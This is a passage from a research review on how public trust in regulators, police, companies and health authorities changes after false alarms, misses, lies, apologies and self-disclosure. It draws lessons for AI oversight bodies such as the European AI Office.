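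Hurst-Wagner and Oswald (2012), in *Impact of deception detection errors on public's trust in the police*, found a similar preference in a less violent setting. They asked 151 people about officers who had to decide whether a suspect was telling the truth. Respondents had more trust in officers who were right, and also in those who disbelieved the suspect, whether or not the suspect was lying.

Unlike the nuclear participants, people in both police studies gave clear credit for being right. But they judged as members of the public whom the police protect, and an innocent suspect would presumably judge differently. An AI company whose safe model a regulator has held back is closer to the suspect's position. A false alarm could therefore raise a regulator's standing with the public while lowering it with the industry.

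People seem less forgiving of false alarms when they are judging a warning signal rather than the person behind it. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) measured how much laboratory participants would pay for warnings of varying accuracy. The results best fitted a rule of thumb that treats false alarms and misses alike. Perhaps participants in the trust experiments credited managers who raised a false alarm for their motives, since the warning itself was worth nothing.

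### How one expert's error affects a profession

In another study, Eiser and White asked participants how much they trusted nuclear plant managers, doctors and computer support staff in general, before and after they read about particular members of these groups making correct or incorrect judgments. When a doctor wrongly judged a situation to be safe, trust in that doctor dropped considerably, and trust in doctors as a whole dropped by a smaller amount.

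Eiser and White explain this by the kind of trust involved. A patient meeting a new doctor has no personal history with them, so the patient relies on the system that trained and licensed the doctor. A bad mistake is therefore evidence about the system as well as the doctor. It is weaker evidence about the system, because even good licensing lets through some doctors who make mistakes, which would account for the smaller drop.

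The researchers called the finding preliminary. They measured general trust in the same session, straight after the examples, so the drop may have faded within days. If it does carry over, it could be larger for AI oversight than for medicine, because there are many doctors but only a handful of public bodies that test advanced AI models. A serious miss by one of these bodies could reasonably make people doubt the others, especially if they share evaluation methods.

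### Repeated false alarms

All these experiments dealt with single events. Eiser and White noted that people may tolerate one false alarm but not several in a row, and they left that question for later research.

One false alarm shows that a regulator is willing to act, but a long series may show that it can't tell danger from safety. Yet even a good regulator will produce many false alarms if the danger is rare. Suppose 5% of cases are dangerous, and the regulator raises an alarm in 90% of those and in 10% of the safe ones. Only 32% of its alarms will be real. If it raised an alarm in 60% of the safe cases, the figure would fall to 7%, and people would learn almost nothing from an alarm. So the public can't judge a regulator by its share of false alarms without knowing how common the danger is.

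Weather warnings provide the best evidence on repeated errors. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes and found that more people died where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. The study controlled for other known factors, but nobody can assign false alarms at random, so unmeasured differences between areas may explain part of the effect.

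Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, link warning errors to people's responses through trust. In a regional survey, people who thought their local tornado warnings were inaccurate had less trust in the US National Weather Service and were less likely to say they would take shelter. A comparison with official records showed that these impressions partly reflected the warnings and tornadoes people had actually experienced.

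*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) found a smaller effect in a controlled experiment. Participants decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a decision aid that was sometimes wrong. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, while a slight reduction in the rate made no significant difference. Stating the probability of freezing improved both the decisions and people's willingness to follow the advice.

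Explanation also seems to help. In *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing note for University College London's Warning Research Centre, Brenda Mackie writes that people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually respond to the next warning as before. But Mackie adds that warnings for hazards with a high rate of false alarms have become less effective over time. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) summarizes the research more optimistically, saying that false alarms generally do not reduce people's response if they understand the basis for the warning.

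A miss can do more lasting damage than a false alarm. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms* compares responses at three volcanoes. No eruption followed the evacuation around La Soufrière in the Caribbean, but observers later judged the evacuation justified. Authorities drew lasting criticism for failing to warn people at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia and Whakaari in New Zealand. The paper suggests presenting alerts as signs of raised risk, as fire-danger ratings do, instead of as predictions that an eruption will happen. If the volcano stays quiet, a forecast of a 30% chance of eruption remains reasonable, but people will remember a flat prediction of an eruption as wrong.

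## Police encounters and the duty to obey

Most of the experiments so far asked people to imagine how an event would change their trust. Research on the police studies encounters that people have actually had, with officers who can stop, search or arrest them. Such encounters are common. In a 2009 Australian survey, 38% of respondents had dealt with the police in the previous year. Large crime surveys give researchers hundreds or thousands of these encounters to compare.

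These surveys also cover legitimacy, which the hazard experiments left out. Researchers often measure it by asking people whether they feel a duty to obey the police even when they disagree with them. The American psychologist Tom Tyler argued in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) that this duty depends heavily on procedural fairness, which means treating people with respect, listening to them, and deciding by neutral rules and explaining them. *Contact and confidence in a digital age* (Higgins and Halkon, 2023), a report for a British think tank, gives the usual explanation that people see an officer as representing the community, so they take respectful treatment as a sign that they belong to it.

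If Tyler is right, fair treatment should build legitimacy just as unfair treatment damages it. Trust asymmetry seriously challenges this theory, because if only unfair treatment affects legitimacy, polite officers avoid damaging it but do not build it.

### Skogan's eight surveys

Wesley Skogan, an American political scientist, made that challenge in 2006 using eight surveys from six American cities, England and Wales, and St Petersburg in Russia. Each survey recorded whether people had recently dealt with the police, how they felt about it, and how much confidence they had in the police generally. He measured confidence by people's answers about how well the police prevented crime, kept order, helped victims and responded to local concerns.

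After allowing for differences such as age and income, Skogan found that people who had a recent bad experience with the police had much less confidence in them than people with no recent contact, while people who had a good experience had barely more. Across the surveys, a bad experience had four to fourteen times the effect of a good one. Skogan concluded that the police can't gain confidence through these encounters and can only limit how much they lose.

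But each survey questioned people only once, so it could not show whether anyone's opinion had changed. Suppose people who come into contact with the police start at 5 on a ten-point confidence scale, perhaps because they live where relations are already poor, while everyone else starts at 6. A good encounter raises confidence by one point and a bad one lowers it by one point. In a survey taken afterwards, the satisfied group is at 6, the same as people with no contact, and the dissatisfied group is at 4. Good contact seems to have no effect and bad contact seems to lower confidence by two points, although the real effects were equal in size.

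People's earlier opinions also affect how they see an encounter. In the Australian survey, people who already had more trust in police fairness were less likely to rate a later encounter badly. So some of the low confidence that Skogan found among dissatisfied people may have caused their dissatisfaction.

*Contact and confidence* (Bradford, Jackson and Stanko, 2009) had the same limitation, since it used a single survey of Londoners, but it separated opinions of the police into effectiveness, fairness and engagement with the community. Bad encounters went with lower ratings of all three. Good encounters went with higher ratings of fairness and engagement, but not of effectiveness. Skogan's questions had leaned towards effectiveness, which may be one reason his results were so bleak.

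### The Australian panel

To measure how an encounter changes attitudes, researchers have to question the same people before and after it. Oliveira's doctoral thesis, *It's a matter of (change over) time* (2022), includes an Australian study that did this and found that encounters could shift attitudes in either direction. In 2007, 2,120 people from a national sample answered a postal survey. In 2009, 1,190 of them answered again, and 440 of those had dealt with the police in the previous 12 months. The police had started 43% of those encounters, mostly by stopping someone.

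The researchers compared people who had good, neutral or bad police contact to people who had none, adjusting for each person's answers in 2007. They analysed the officer's conduct (process) separately from whether the person was happy with the result (outcome). The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary.

| Opinion in 2009 | Good process | Bad process | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
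|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in police fairness | +0.52 | −0.26 | +0.27 | −0.37 |
| Trust in police effectiveness | no clear change | −0.32 | no clear change | −0.54 |
| Duty to obey | +0.72 | −0.20 | +0.58 | −0.28 |

Skogan's pattern appears only in the middle row. For trust in fairness, the researchers judged the effects of good and bad encounters to be similar in size because the margins of error overlapped. The asymmetry reversed for duty to obey, where good treatment had more than three times the effect of bad treatment.

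These gains depend on very few people. Only 9% of those with contact, about 40 people, were in the good-process group, while 54% were in the bad-process group and 37% in the neutral one. For outcomes, the split was 16% good, 50% neutral and 34% bad.

The cut-off points came from latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers, rather than from the researchers' own choice. The analysis produced three groups. People in the top group mostly "strongly agreed" that the officer had treated them well, those in the middle group mostly "agreed", and those in the bottom group mostly answered "neither agree nor disagree" or worse. The researchers argued that a merely satisfactory encounter is neutral because Australians generally expect decent treatment.

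That definition is reasonable for a surprise but very demanding for good contact. Gallup found that 68% of Black Americans and 82% of White Americans described their police encounters in the past year as positive overall. The definition also leads to comparing the most enthusiastic people with a bottom group that includes many who were only lukewarm, which makes the effect of good encounters look larger.

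The result depends on the definition of a good encounter. If people who merely "agreed" also count as having had one, and their trust in police fairness did not change, the average gain after good treatment falls from 0.52 to about 0.10, well below the 0.26 that people lost after bad treatment. For outcomes, the neutral group's duty to obey fell by 0.16, so combining the two groups leaves a gain of about 0.02 against a loss of 0.28. On this looser definition, Skogan was nearly right. The Australian results are better evidence that exceptionally good treatment raises trust than that ordinary politeness does.

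The total effect of contact also depends on how often people are treated well or badly. Averaged over everyone who had contact, good treatment added about 0.05 to trust in fairness (0.52 for 9% of them) and bad treatment removed about 0.14 (0.26 for 54%). Trust in fairness would have fallen overall, even though a good encounter had twice the effect of a bad one.

The panel design doesn't solve every problem. People described the encounter and gave their current opinion of the police in the same 2009 questionnaire, so someone who ticks "strongly agree" to everything would appear to have had both a good encounter and a strong sense of duty. Someone whose opinion had soured in 2008 for other reasons might also have judged a 2009 encounter more harshly. The researchers did not claim to have shown cause and effect, and they warned that asymmetry might be stronger in countries where people trust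 the police less.

### Being fair and being effective

The police can score well on fairness and badly on effectiveness, or the reverse. For example, a burglary victim may find an officer kind and attentive but never get the stolen laptop back.

In a second analysis, limited to people who had had contact with the police, the officer's behavior predicted changes in trust in police fairness, while the outcome of the encounter predicted changes in trust in police effectiveness. Only the outcome predicted changes in people's sense of a duty to obey. This counts against Tyler's theory, under which treatment should matter more, and it weakens the case for reading the +0.72 in the table as an effect of fair conduct alone.

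The results also conflict with research on how people judge individuals, which suggested that good performances weigh more than bad ones when people assess ability. In Australia, good outcomes did not improve people's views of how effective the police were. One possible reason is that the laboratory studies used impressive feats, whereas a police officer who sorts out a problem has only done what people expect. A single success is also weak evidence of how well the police control crime across a city.

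London crime victims show a milder asymmetry. Higgins and Halkon, whose report had funding from two technology companies, analysed a survey by the mayor's policing office. About two-thirds of victims were satisfied with the service, and just under half of those said it had improved their opinion of the police. A quarter were dissatisfied, and six in ten of those said it had worsened their opinion. A bad experience was therefore more likely than a good one to change a victim's opinion, but satisfied victims were much more common, so about 30 in every 100 victims ended up with a better opinion and only 15 with a worse one.

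The asymmetry appeared only among victims who had thought highly of the police beforehand. That fits the arithmetic in the opening section, where people with high trust have more of it to lose. But the victims were reporting how their own opinions had changed, and Graham and Coppock found such self-reports unreliable.

Thompson and Pickett (2021), in *Asymmetry in process-based model relationships*, avoided that weakness by following young people in the American justice system and comparing each person's answers over time. This removes the influence of anything about a person that stays the same, such as a difficult childhood. They also added up the rises and falls in each person's rating of police fairness separately, so they could check whether each was followed by a matching change in legitimacy. If a rating went from 3 to 4 and then to 2, the total rise was one point and the total fall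 was two.

Rises and falls in young people's overall view of police fairness had similar effects on legitimacy, but the effects of their views of particular encounters were asymmetrical. This makes sense if people see a single polite conversation as weak evidence, but treat a change in their general impression, built up over many experiences, as strong evidence in either direction. Changes in legitimacy also predicted how many kinds of offence the young people committed, and gains mattered as much as losses. The general impression and the legitimacy score are both opinions of the police, so some of the link between them could reflect changes in how much a person likes the police overall.

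Researchers disagree about whether bad encounters do more damage when the police initiate them. Skogan and the London researchers both found a stronger asymmetry in those cases. *Making Every Encounter Count*, published by NIJ, the research arm of the US Justice Department, describes a Chicago project in which bad encounters did more harm when the citizen had made contact, perhaps because people who ask for help expect to get it.

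### Trials of fairer policing

Surveys can't settle how much of this the police control because people aren't randomly assigned to good and bad officers, but experiments can come close to doing that. In one, 266 people watched a video of a traffic stop in which the officer was fair, unfair or neutral. The fair version raised trust and the sense of duty to obey, and the unfair version lowered them by more. Both versions affected opinions of that officer much more than opinions of the police as a whole.

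Trials with real officers have produced mixed results. Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues gave police in Queensland, Australia, a script for roadside breath tests that included the elements of procedural fairness. Drivers who heard it had a higher opinion of the encounter and of the police generally. When Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford ran a similar trial in Scotland, satisfaction fell at the sites using the new approach relative to the other sites, and general trust did not improve.

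Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, tested intensive training for officers in high-crime areas of several American cities. The trained officers behaved more fairly and made fewer arrests, crime fell, and residents were less likely to think the police harassed people or used unnecessary force. But residents' ratings of police fairness and legitimacy did not differ significantly from those in areas where officers had not received the training. *Problem‐oriented policing for reducing crime and disorder*, a review of a different approach in which officers address the causes of local crime, also found little effect on legitimacy in the six studies that measured it.

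It therefore seems easier to improve police conduct than the police's reputation. One reason may be that people already give the police the benefit of the doubt. In *Citizens' Subjective Experience and Police Action*, Worden and McLean (2017) found that citizens rated encounters more generously than trained observers did, which leaves less room for better conduct to raise ratings. They still found asymmetrical effects, but concluded that a bias towards bad news did not cause them. Searches lowered citizens' ratings sharply, except when the person had agreed to be searched.

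### How long the damage lasts

Two waves of a survey show little about recovery, but researchers in São Paulo have followed people for longer. Komatsu, Theodoro and colleagues interviewed 684 schoolchildren every year from the age of about 11 to 13 for *Contacts with Police Officers and Changes in Police Legitimacy Perceptions* (2021), and recorded whether they had bad contact with the police, such as being stopped or seeing officers beat someone.

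At the first interview, 90% of children who had ever had bad contact with the police agreed that people must obey them even when they disagree, compared with 92% of other children. A year later, support for obedience had dropped markedly among children whose first bad contact came after that interview. Children whose only bad contact came before it supported obedience about as much as those who had never had any. Repeated bad contact lowered support more, and support recovered when the bad contact stopped.

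By the third interview, children with two earlier periods of bad contact and none in the past year supported police authority more than children who had never had bad contact. Only 187 children had reported bad contact at the start, so this group must have been small, and such a strong recovery may be due to chance. The study also recorded only bad contact, so it can't show whether good contact builds legitimacy at the same speed.

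Oliveira found a more mixed pattern in São Paulo. Aggressive stops, such as those at gunpoint, affected people's view of police fairness only in the short term, but had a long-term effect on the belief that the police intrude too much in people's lives.

The evidence from police encounters is some of the best available on the claim that lost trust is slow to return, and it supports the claim only partially. The people studied have police around them all the time and so have many chances to revise their opinion, whereas an AI oversight body that fails once may not be in the news again for a year.

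### An authority that few people meet

Almost nobody will ever deal with the European AI Office, so the evidence on procedural fairness applies most directly to AI developers, whose staff do. A developer answering a formal request for information is somewhat like a driver stopped at a checkpoint. But a company has lawyers and shareholders, and whether it complies may depend more on the size of the fine than on a sense of duty.

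Everyone else encounters the regulator through the news. Police research suggests that routine conduct has little effect on people who aren't directly involved. *Police stops to reduce crime*, a systematic review, reports that stops may harm the attitudes of the people stopped without affecting the wider community. Vera, a justice research organisation, surveyed nearly 2,000 people in five New York precincts over nine months and found that opinions of the police were positive and quite stable.

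A shocking event can lower trust beyond the place where it happens. In *Police violence reduces trust in the police among Black residents*, Ben-Menachem and Torrats-Espinosa used a large survey that happened to be under way in Chicago when police in Kenosha, Wisconsin, shot Jacob Blake, a Black man, in 2020. They compared people interviewed in the four weeks before the shooting with similar people interviewed in the four weeks after. Trust in the police fell among Black residents, although the officer belonged to another city's force in another state. This supports the earlier suggestion that a failure at one AI oversight body could lower trust in the others, perhaps most of all among people who already feel at risk from the technology.

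The public is also likely to judge an AI regulator mainly on effectiveness, because people who never deal with it can't see how it treats anyone. In the Australian panel, trust in effectiveness was the only kind of trust that good experiences did not raise. A regulator could show its fairness by publishing the reasons for its decisions and the companies' replies, but the police trials did not test whether reading about fair treatment of someone else builds trust. The nearest evidence is the traffic-stop video, which only weakly affected opinions of the police in general.

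Keeping people informed may help a little. In the London survey, people who felt informed about police work rated the police as more effective, as did people who regularly saw patrols. Neither requires talking to an officer. But people who already like the police may pay more attention to what the police publish, and a single survey can't show which came first.

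## Trust games: early breaches, lies and apologies

Surveys of police contact follow real encounters, but researchers can't control how an officer behaves or what happens afterwards. They can control both in a laboratory game. The usual one is the trust game, which the economists Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe published in 1995. One player receives some money and can keep it or pass it to a partner. The experimenter multiplies whatever the player passes, usually by three, and the partner decides how much to return. The first player gains from passing only if the partner returns more than was passed, and has no way to make the partner do so. The choice to pass therefore shows how willing someone is to rely on the partner.

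Participants in the news-item experiments mostly guessed how their trust would change, whereas players in a trust game risk losing money. The game can also run for several rounds, so researchers can deliberately damage trust and then see whether it recovers. Ratings of news items can't show recovery because the reader never learns what the managers did next.

### Selfish acts and lies

In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) ran a seven-round trust game with 262 students. In each round a student could keep $6 or pass it to a partner, and passing turned it into $18. The partner was really a script that returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five.

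Before each of the first two rounds, the script also sent half the students a note falsely offering to return $12, then returned nothing. Before round three, some students received a promise that the partner would return $9 every time, some an apology, some both and the rest neither. The researchers fitted a curve to the students' choices and used it to estimate how many would pass money in the long run. The table gives those estimates, calculated from the earnings in the paper.

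| Message before round three | Students passing in the long run, no earlier lies | Students passing in the long run, after two lies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 52% |
| Promise | 90% | 60% |
| Apology | 92% | 58% |
| Promise and apology | 86% | 73% |

Fair behaviour restored trust after selfishness alone, with or without a message, but restored much less of it after selfishness and lies. The differences among the four messages could be due to chance.

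The lies slowed the recovery of trust. Among students who had received no message, those whose partner had lied were about as likely to pass in round three as those whose partner had only been selfish. The students who had met only selfishness then began to trust again, while those who had been lied to lagged behind by 15 percentage points in round four, 30 in round five and 36 in round six.

The promise worked quickly, but only for students who had not been lied to. Among them, it raised passing in round three by 58 points, though those who received no promise had nearly caught up by round six. After lies, the promise raised passing in round three by only about 7 points. This is a serious problem for a regulator, which relies heavily on public statements to reassure people. A regulator caught lying would lose some trust, and its later assurances would do less to win it back.

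Schweitzer and colleagues concluded that trust never fully recovers from deception, but they observed only four rounds of fair play before the last one. The long-run gap of 37 points is a projection, with a margin of error from about 4 to 70 points. The deceived students had also lost more money, because the false offers led more of them to pass money. Judging by the earnings, about 67% of them did so in the first two rounds, compared with about 47% of the students who had received no offer. Some of the lasting distrust may therefore come from the losses rather than the lies.

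Lying earned the partner about $3.57 more per round in the first two rounds but cost about $2.53 per round in rounds three to six, so about three of those later rounds would erase the early gain. Unlike a con artist, a public body usually can't leave before that happens.

Some officials lie to prevent panic and gain nothing from it. *Prosocial Lies* (2014) found that well-meant lies can raise trust in the liar's kindness while lowering trust in the liar's integrity. This would be a worse result for a regulator than for a friend, because a regulator's statements are useful only if people believe them.

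### A bad start

In the experiment on lies, the partner misbehaved from the first round. *Getting Off on the Wrong Foot* (Lount, Zhong and colleagues, 2008) used a repeated prisoner's dilemma to test whether it matters when a partner misbehaves. In this game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Both do well if both cooperate, but in any single round each player earns more by defecting.

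A computer played the partner. It defected in two consecutive rounds (1 and 2, 6 and 7, or 11 and 12) and otherwise cooperated. In a control group, it never defected. After the breach and 20 cooperative rounds, the researchers announced that ten rounds remained. Cooperating is riskier near the end because there is less time to punish a cheat, so they treated cooperation in those ten rounds as a measure of trust. They ran the experiment with 138 students and then again with 108 others.

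| When the partner defected | Cooperation in last ten rounds, first experiment | Cooperation in last ten rounds, second experiment | Trustworthiness rating out of 7, first experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1 and 2 | 69% | 61% | 4.57 |
| Rounds 6 and 7 | 77% | 82% | 5.19 |
| Rounds 11 and 12 | 92% | 86% | 5.07 |
| Never | 88% | 83% | 6.28 |

An immediate breach did lasting damage in both experiments, even though 30 cooperative rounds followed it. When the breach came after ten cooperative rounds, it did almost no lasting damage to behaviour. Students cooperated as often as the control group, but still rated the partner more than a point less trustworthy. In the last round, students who had met a breach at any time cooperated less than those who had not, although this difference was only just significant after the researchers pooled both experiments.

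The evidence about timing is mixed. An earlier experiment by William Bottom and three colleagues, which also used a prisoner's dilemma, found that defections after 15 cooperative rounds caused more anger and less cooperation than defections after five. Bottom's team did not test a breach in the first round, so both results could be correct. A breach could do the most damage at the start, when people have no good experience to weigh against it, and also do harm after a long relationship, when it feels like a betrayal. Two experiments aren't enough to establish that pattern.

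Cooperation is also an imperfect measure of trust. The computer cooperated for 30 rounds no matter what the student did, so a student who trusted it completely could have made more money by cheating it. After an immediate breach, some students may have cooperated less because they were taking advantage of a partner they did not want to treat fairly.

If the result carries over, it matters for the European AI Office, because an early breach would come before the office had much of a record to offset it. However, the students had read a text on the benefits of cooperation just before playing, so they probably expected better from their partner than most people expect from a new agency.

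### Are bad impressions easier to change?

Siegel, Mathys and colleagues (2018), in *Beliefs about bad people are volatile*, reported a finding that seems to conflict with the bad-start result. Their participants watched two fictional people decide whether to give a stranger painful electric shocks for money. The "bad" one would give an extra shock for £0.43, and the "good" one for £2.40. Participants predicted each choice, saw the answer, and regularly rated the person from "nasty" to "nice". The researchers chose the sequences so that a perfect Bayesian learner would learn equally well about both people. This avoids the problem with Slovic's items, where the bad news was often better evidence than the good.

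Participants were less sure of their opinion of the bad person and changed it more readily. This result appeared in every sample, each of which had between 38 and 189 people. It did not appear when participants judged basketball skill, so it seems to concern moral character.

In the last study, 364 participants rated a fictional person whose behaviour changed partway through. Ratings moved by 19 points on average for characters who started out bad and 15 for those who started out good. But they moved by 22 points when behaviour got worse and only 11 when it improved by the same amount. So participants revised bad opinions more than good ones, yet still reacted more to bad news. The stronger reaction to bad news may arise partly because ratings that were already high had little room to rise.

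Molly Crockett, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that a good brain system would not write someone off at the first sign of trouble. This need not contradict the bad-start result, because Siegel's participants were onlookers who lost nothing and had to predict the next choice, which rewards an open mind, whereas Lount's students had lost out themselves. Siegel and colleagues warn that they studied only mild wrongs, so their results may not apply to a serious abuse of power. Most people will watch an AI regulator's mistakes as onlookers, which gives some reason to hope that a poor first impression can be changed.

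### Apologising, denying and staying silent

The apology in the game with lies had no clear effect, but Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) found in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* that apologies can work, depending on the offence. They showed 200 students a video of a job interview with an accountant who had filed an incorrect tax return in her last job. Some students heard that she had not known the tax rules (a competence breach), and others that she had done it deliberately (an integrity breach). She then either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics. In a second experiment, 444 students saw the same videos and then read a ruling from the state accountancy board that found her guilty or innocent.

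The table shows average scores out of 7 for her integrity and for how likely students were to hire her.

| Accusation and reply | Integrity, guilt unknown | Integrity, found guilty | Hiring, guilt unknown | Hiring, found guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know the rules, apologised | 5.32 | 4.60 | 4.56 | 4.21 |
| Did not know the rules, denied it | 4.27 | 2.62 | 4.22 | 2.85 |
| Did it deliberately, apologised | 2.73 | 2.63 | 3.57 | 4.07 |
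| Did it deliberately, denied it | 4.39 | 2.72 | 4.45 | 2.82 |

After a competence breach, apologising was better in every column. After an integrity breach, denial was better as long as nobody knew the truth. The explanation comes from the studies of personality traits. People accept that a capable person can make a mistake, but they take one deliberate fraud as proof of dishonesty, so admitting fraud loses more trust than expressing regret restores.

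The last two rows show that a guilty person can have an incentive to lie. After the board found her guilty of deliberate fraud, students thought her no less honest if she had denied it than if she had apologised, but they were less willing to hire her if she had denied it. Denial raises her hiring score by 0.88 points if the truth stays hidden and lowers it by 1.25 if it comes out, so someone who cared only about getting the job would do better to deny whenever the chance of exposure is below about 41%. This figure is rough because it combines two groups of students. But it means that trust after a denial is poor evidence that the denial was true, and that an outside investigator, such as the accountancy board, gives people much more reason to be honest.

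An innocent person who apologised for fraud also scored lower on integrity (3.39) than one who denied it (5.30). An agency should not apologise for corruption that did not happen just to seem humble.

The same incorrect tax return produced opposite advice depending on how the recruiter described it. If an AI regulator misses a dangerous flaw in a model, the public will care whether its testers overlooked the flaw or its managers ignored it to please the company. An apology would probably do more good if it made clear which happened.

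The same team found the pattern again in *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007), which added a third reply, silence, in which the accused neither confirmed nor denied the charge. Like an apology, silence did nothing to remove the suspicion of guilt, and like a denial, it gave no sign of reform. Agencies often decline to comment while an inquiry is under way, sometimes because the law requires it, and they may lose trust as a result.

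An apology worked in the interviews but not in the trust game, perhaps because the accountant's apology included a promise to do better. Schweitzer and colleagues tested the apology and the promise separately and found that only the promise helped restore trust. Their apology also offered no explanation or compensation, and it came from someone who had just taken the students' money, whereas the students who watched the accountant had not lost anything.

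Apologies fare worse in studies of companies. *Denial outperforms apology* (Fuoli et al.) tested the replies of a company accused of corruption, and denial worked better even when the evidence of guilt was strong. In the accountant study, by contrast, a finding of guilt removed most of the advantage of denying. ASU News' *When companies say 'sorry,' it doesn't always help their reputation* (2021) interviewed a researcher whose team had coded companies' responses to real crises and measured the tone of media coverage over the following week. Apologies could make coverage worse, which the researcher attributed to the admission of guilt. However, companies with the worst cases may be under the most pressure to apologise, which could also explain the worse coverage. A week is also too short to show whether an apology helps later.

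### Companies that reveal their own bad news

An organisation usually learns of its own failure first, so it has to decide whether to announce it before deciding whether to apologise. In three experiments with Dutch students, *Softening the Blow* (Fennis and Stroebe, 2013) compared companies that announced bad news themselves with companies whose bad news came out through somebody else.

In the first, 65 students read that a drug company's cholesterol medicine could cause headaches. Some read that the company had announced this at a press conference, and the others that an outside agency had discovered it. Afterwards the students could order a free health-check CD-ROM from the same company. Of those who read that the company had come forward, 59% ordered it, compared with 13% of the others. That is a large difference in actual behaviour, but it comes from only 24 orders.

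The second experiment, with 71 students, concerned a chemical company that had spilled waste into the Rhine. The researchers gave the company a history of either success or trouble. With a poor reputation, it scored 2.83 out of 5 for trustworthiness if it reported the spill itself and 2.31 if an environmental group did. With a good reputation, it scored about 2.8 either way. The third experiment, with 74 students, concerned an insurer that had wrongly rejected customers' claims, and the pattern was the same. Coming forward helped the insurer only if it had a poor reputation, and even then it was rated less trustworthy than an insurer with a good reputation.

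One explanation is that a voluntary confession from a disreputable company surprises people, who expect it to hide its failures. They expect a respected company to confess, so it gets no extra credit for doing so. By contrast, distrustful people tended to discount good news about nuclear power, perhaps because good news is easier to dismiss as self-serving than a confession is.

The samples were small, and the reputation effect was only just significant in the third experiment. Nobody measured trust before the bad news, so it isn't clear whether coming forward restored trust or only limited the loss. In the second experiment, the "poor reputation" consisted mainly of disappointing profits and angry shareholders, which differs from a reputation for dishonesty.

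Studies in other settings had similar results. Kipling Williams and colleagues ran mock trials in which jurors thought better of a defendant who revealed damaging evidence before the prosecution could. In a 1992 study, voters who heard about a politician's scandal from the politician himself liked him almost as much as voters who heard of no scandal.

These results don't necessarily contradict the advantage of denial, because the experiments made different comparisons. The denial experiments compared confessing with disputing a charge, where some people may go on believing the denial. Fennis and Stroebe compared a company that confessed with one that somebody else exposed. The facts came out in both cases, so their study, like the nuclear experiment on concealed errors, can't show whether openness works better than a successful cover-up. The case for a regulator to come forward is therefore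 strongest when exposure is likely, for instance because the company it tested also knows about the failure.

### From two strangers to an institution

Players in a trust game know nothing about their partner and have no reason to make excuses for them, but people often already have opinions about public bodies. Kim, Park and Young (2020), in *The Psychology of Motivated versus Rational Impression Updating*, argue that someone with a strong prior belief can reasonably protect it by finding a special explanation for evidence that doesn't fit. Someone who trusts a regulator may blame a failure on one official, and someone who distrusts it may put a success down to luck. Games between strangers leave this out, so they probably exaggerate how quickly trust in a well-known institution moves in either direction, though a new AI oversight body is closer to a stranger.

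The games also make trust easier to recover than it is outside the laboratory. Students in the game with lies learned what their partner would have returned even when they had kept their money, and Schweitzer and colleagues admit that this favours recovery. In ordinary life, as Slovic noted, distrust leads people to miss the experiences that might change their minds. Five fair rounds in an afternoon might correspond to years of regulatory decisions that hardly anyone notices.

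Unlike a stranger, an institution can dismiss the people responsible, change its rules or accept an outside overseer. Kim and colleagues, who ran the accountant study, suggested testing these responses, and a later paper, *Repairing trust with individuals*, lists penance, regulation and reparation among the acts that have helped in other experiments. Unlike an apology, accepting regulation of its own conduct gives people something to rely on besides the institution's word.

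The stakes also differ. A student who loses $6 to a scripted partner knows who took it. If an AI regulator misses a flaw, most citizens see no loss, and those who are harmed may blame the developer. Citizens also have to live under a regulator's rules after they stop trusting it, and these games do not measure whether they still regard it as legitimate.

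## Vaccine regulators: pauses, frank warnings and a discovered deception

Vaccination tests trust at higher stakes than a trust game, which lasts an afternoon and puts a few dollars at risk. People who accept a vaccine rely on regulators and health workers whose judgment they can't check, and governments count how many people get vaccinated. In 2021, European and American regulators paused the use of two COVID-19 vaccines as a precaution. That year, researchers also tested what happens when health authorities are frank about a vaccine's drawbacks. In 2011, Pakistanis learned that the CIA had used a vaccination campaign as cover for spying.

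### The AstraZeneca pause

By 10 March 2021, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, had reports of 30 cases of blood clots among about five million Europeans who had received the AstraZeneca vaccine. Between 10 and 16 March, 19 countries stopped using it, according to *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022). The World Health Organization recommended that countries keep using it. The EMA said clots were no more common among vaccinated people than in the general population. On 18 March it declared the vaccine safe to use, and most countries resumed within about a week, though Denmark and Norway never did.

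Many experts warned that the pause would damage public confidence. YouGov polled about 8,000 people in seven countries from 12 to 18 March. In France, Germany, Spain and Italy, more people thought the vaccine unsafe than safe, which earlier polls had not found. This was consistent with the warnings, but people had heard about the clots as well as the pause, and the poll could not separate their effects.

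Jain and Lorgelly tried to estimate the effect of the pauses on vaccination by comparing the 19 countries that paused with nine that carried on. They subtracted the change in vaccination in the second group from the change in the first, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally. By this measure, 0.52% fewer people in the countries that paused had a first dose of any COVID-19 vaccine and 1.49% fewer had both doses, while first doses of AstraZeneca were 0.56% higher. All these differences could be due to chance.

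The study shows that the pause did not cause a collapse in uptake, but it can't rule out a moderate loss, because its reported statistics imply a margin of error of about six percentage points either way for first doses. Vaccines were also scarce in most of Europe at the time, so someone else in the queue could take a refused dose. The researchers adjusted for supply, but no adjustment can detect refusals that were offset in this way.

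Surveys can detect reluctance that the vaccination figures miss. Carrieri, Guthmuller and Wübker (2023), in *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*, analysed weekly answers from more than 35,000 people in the EU. About a quarter said they were unlikely to get vaccinated. That share rose by four percentage points in the week after the suspensions and then mostly fell back. The rise was eight points larger among people with low trust in science than among people with high trust, who hardly changed their minds.

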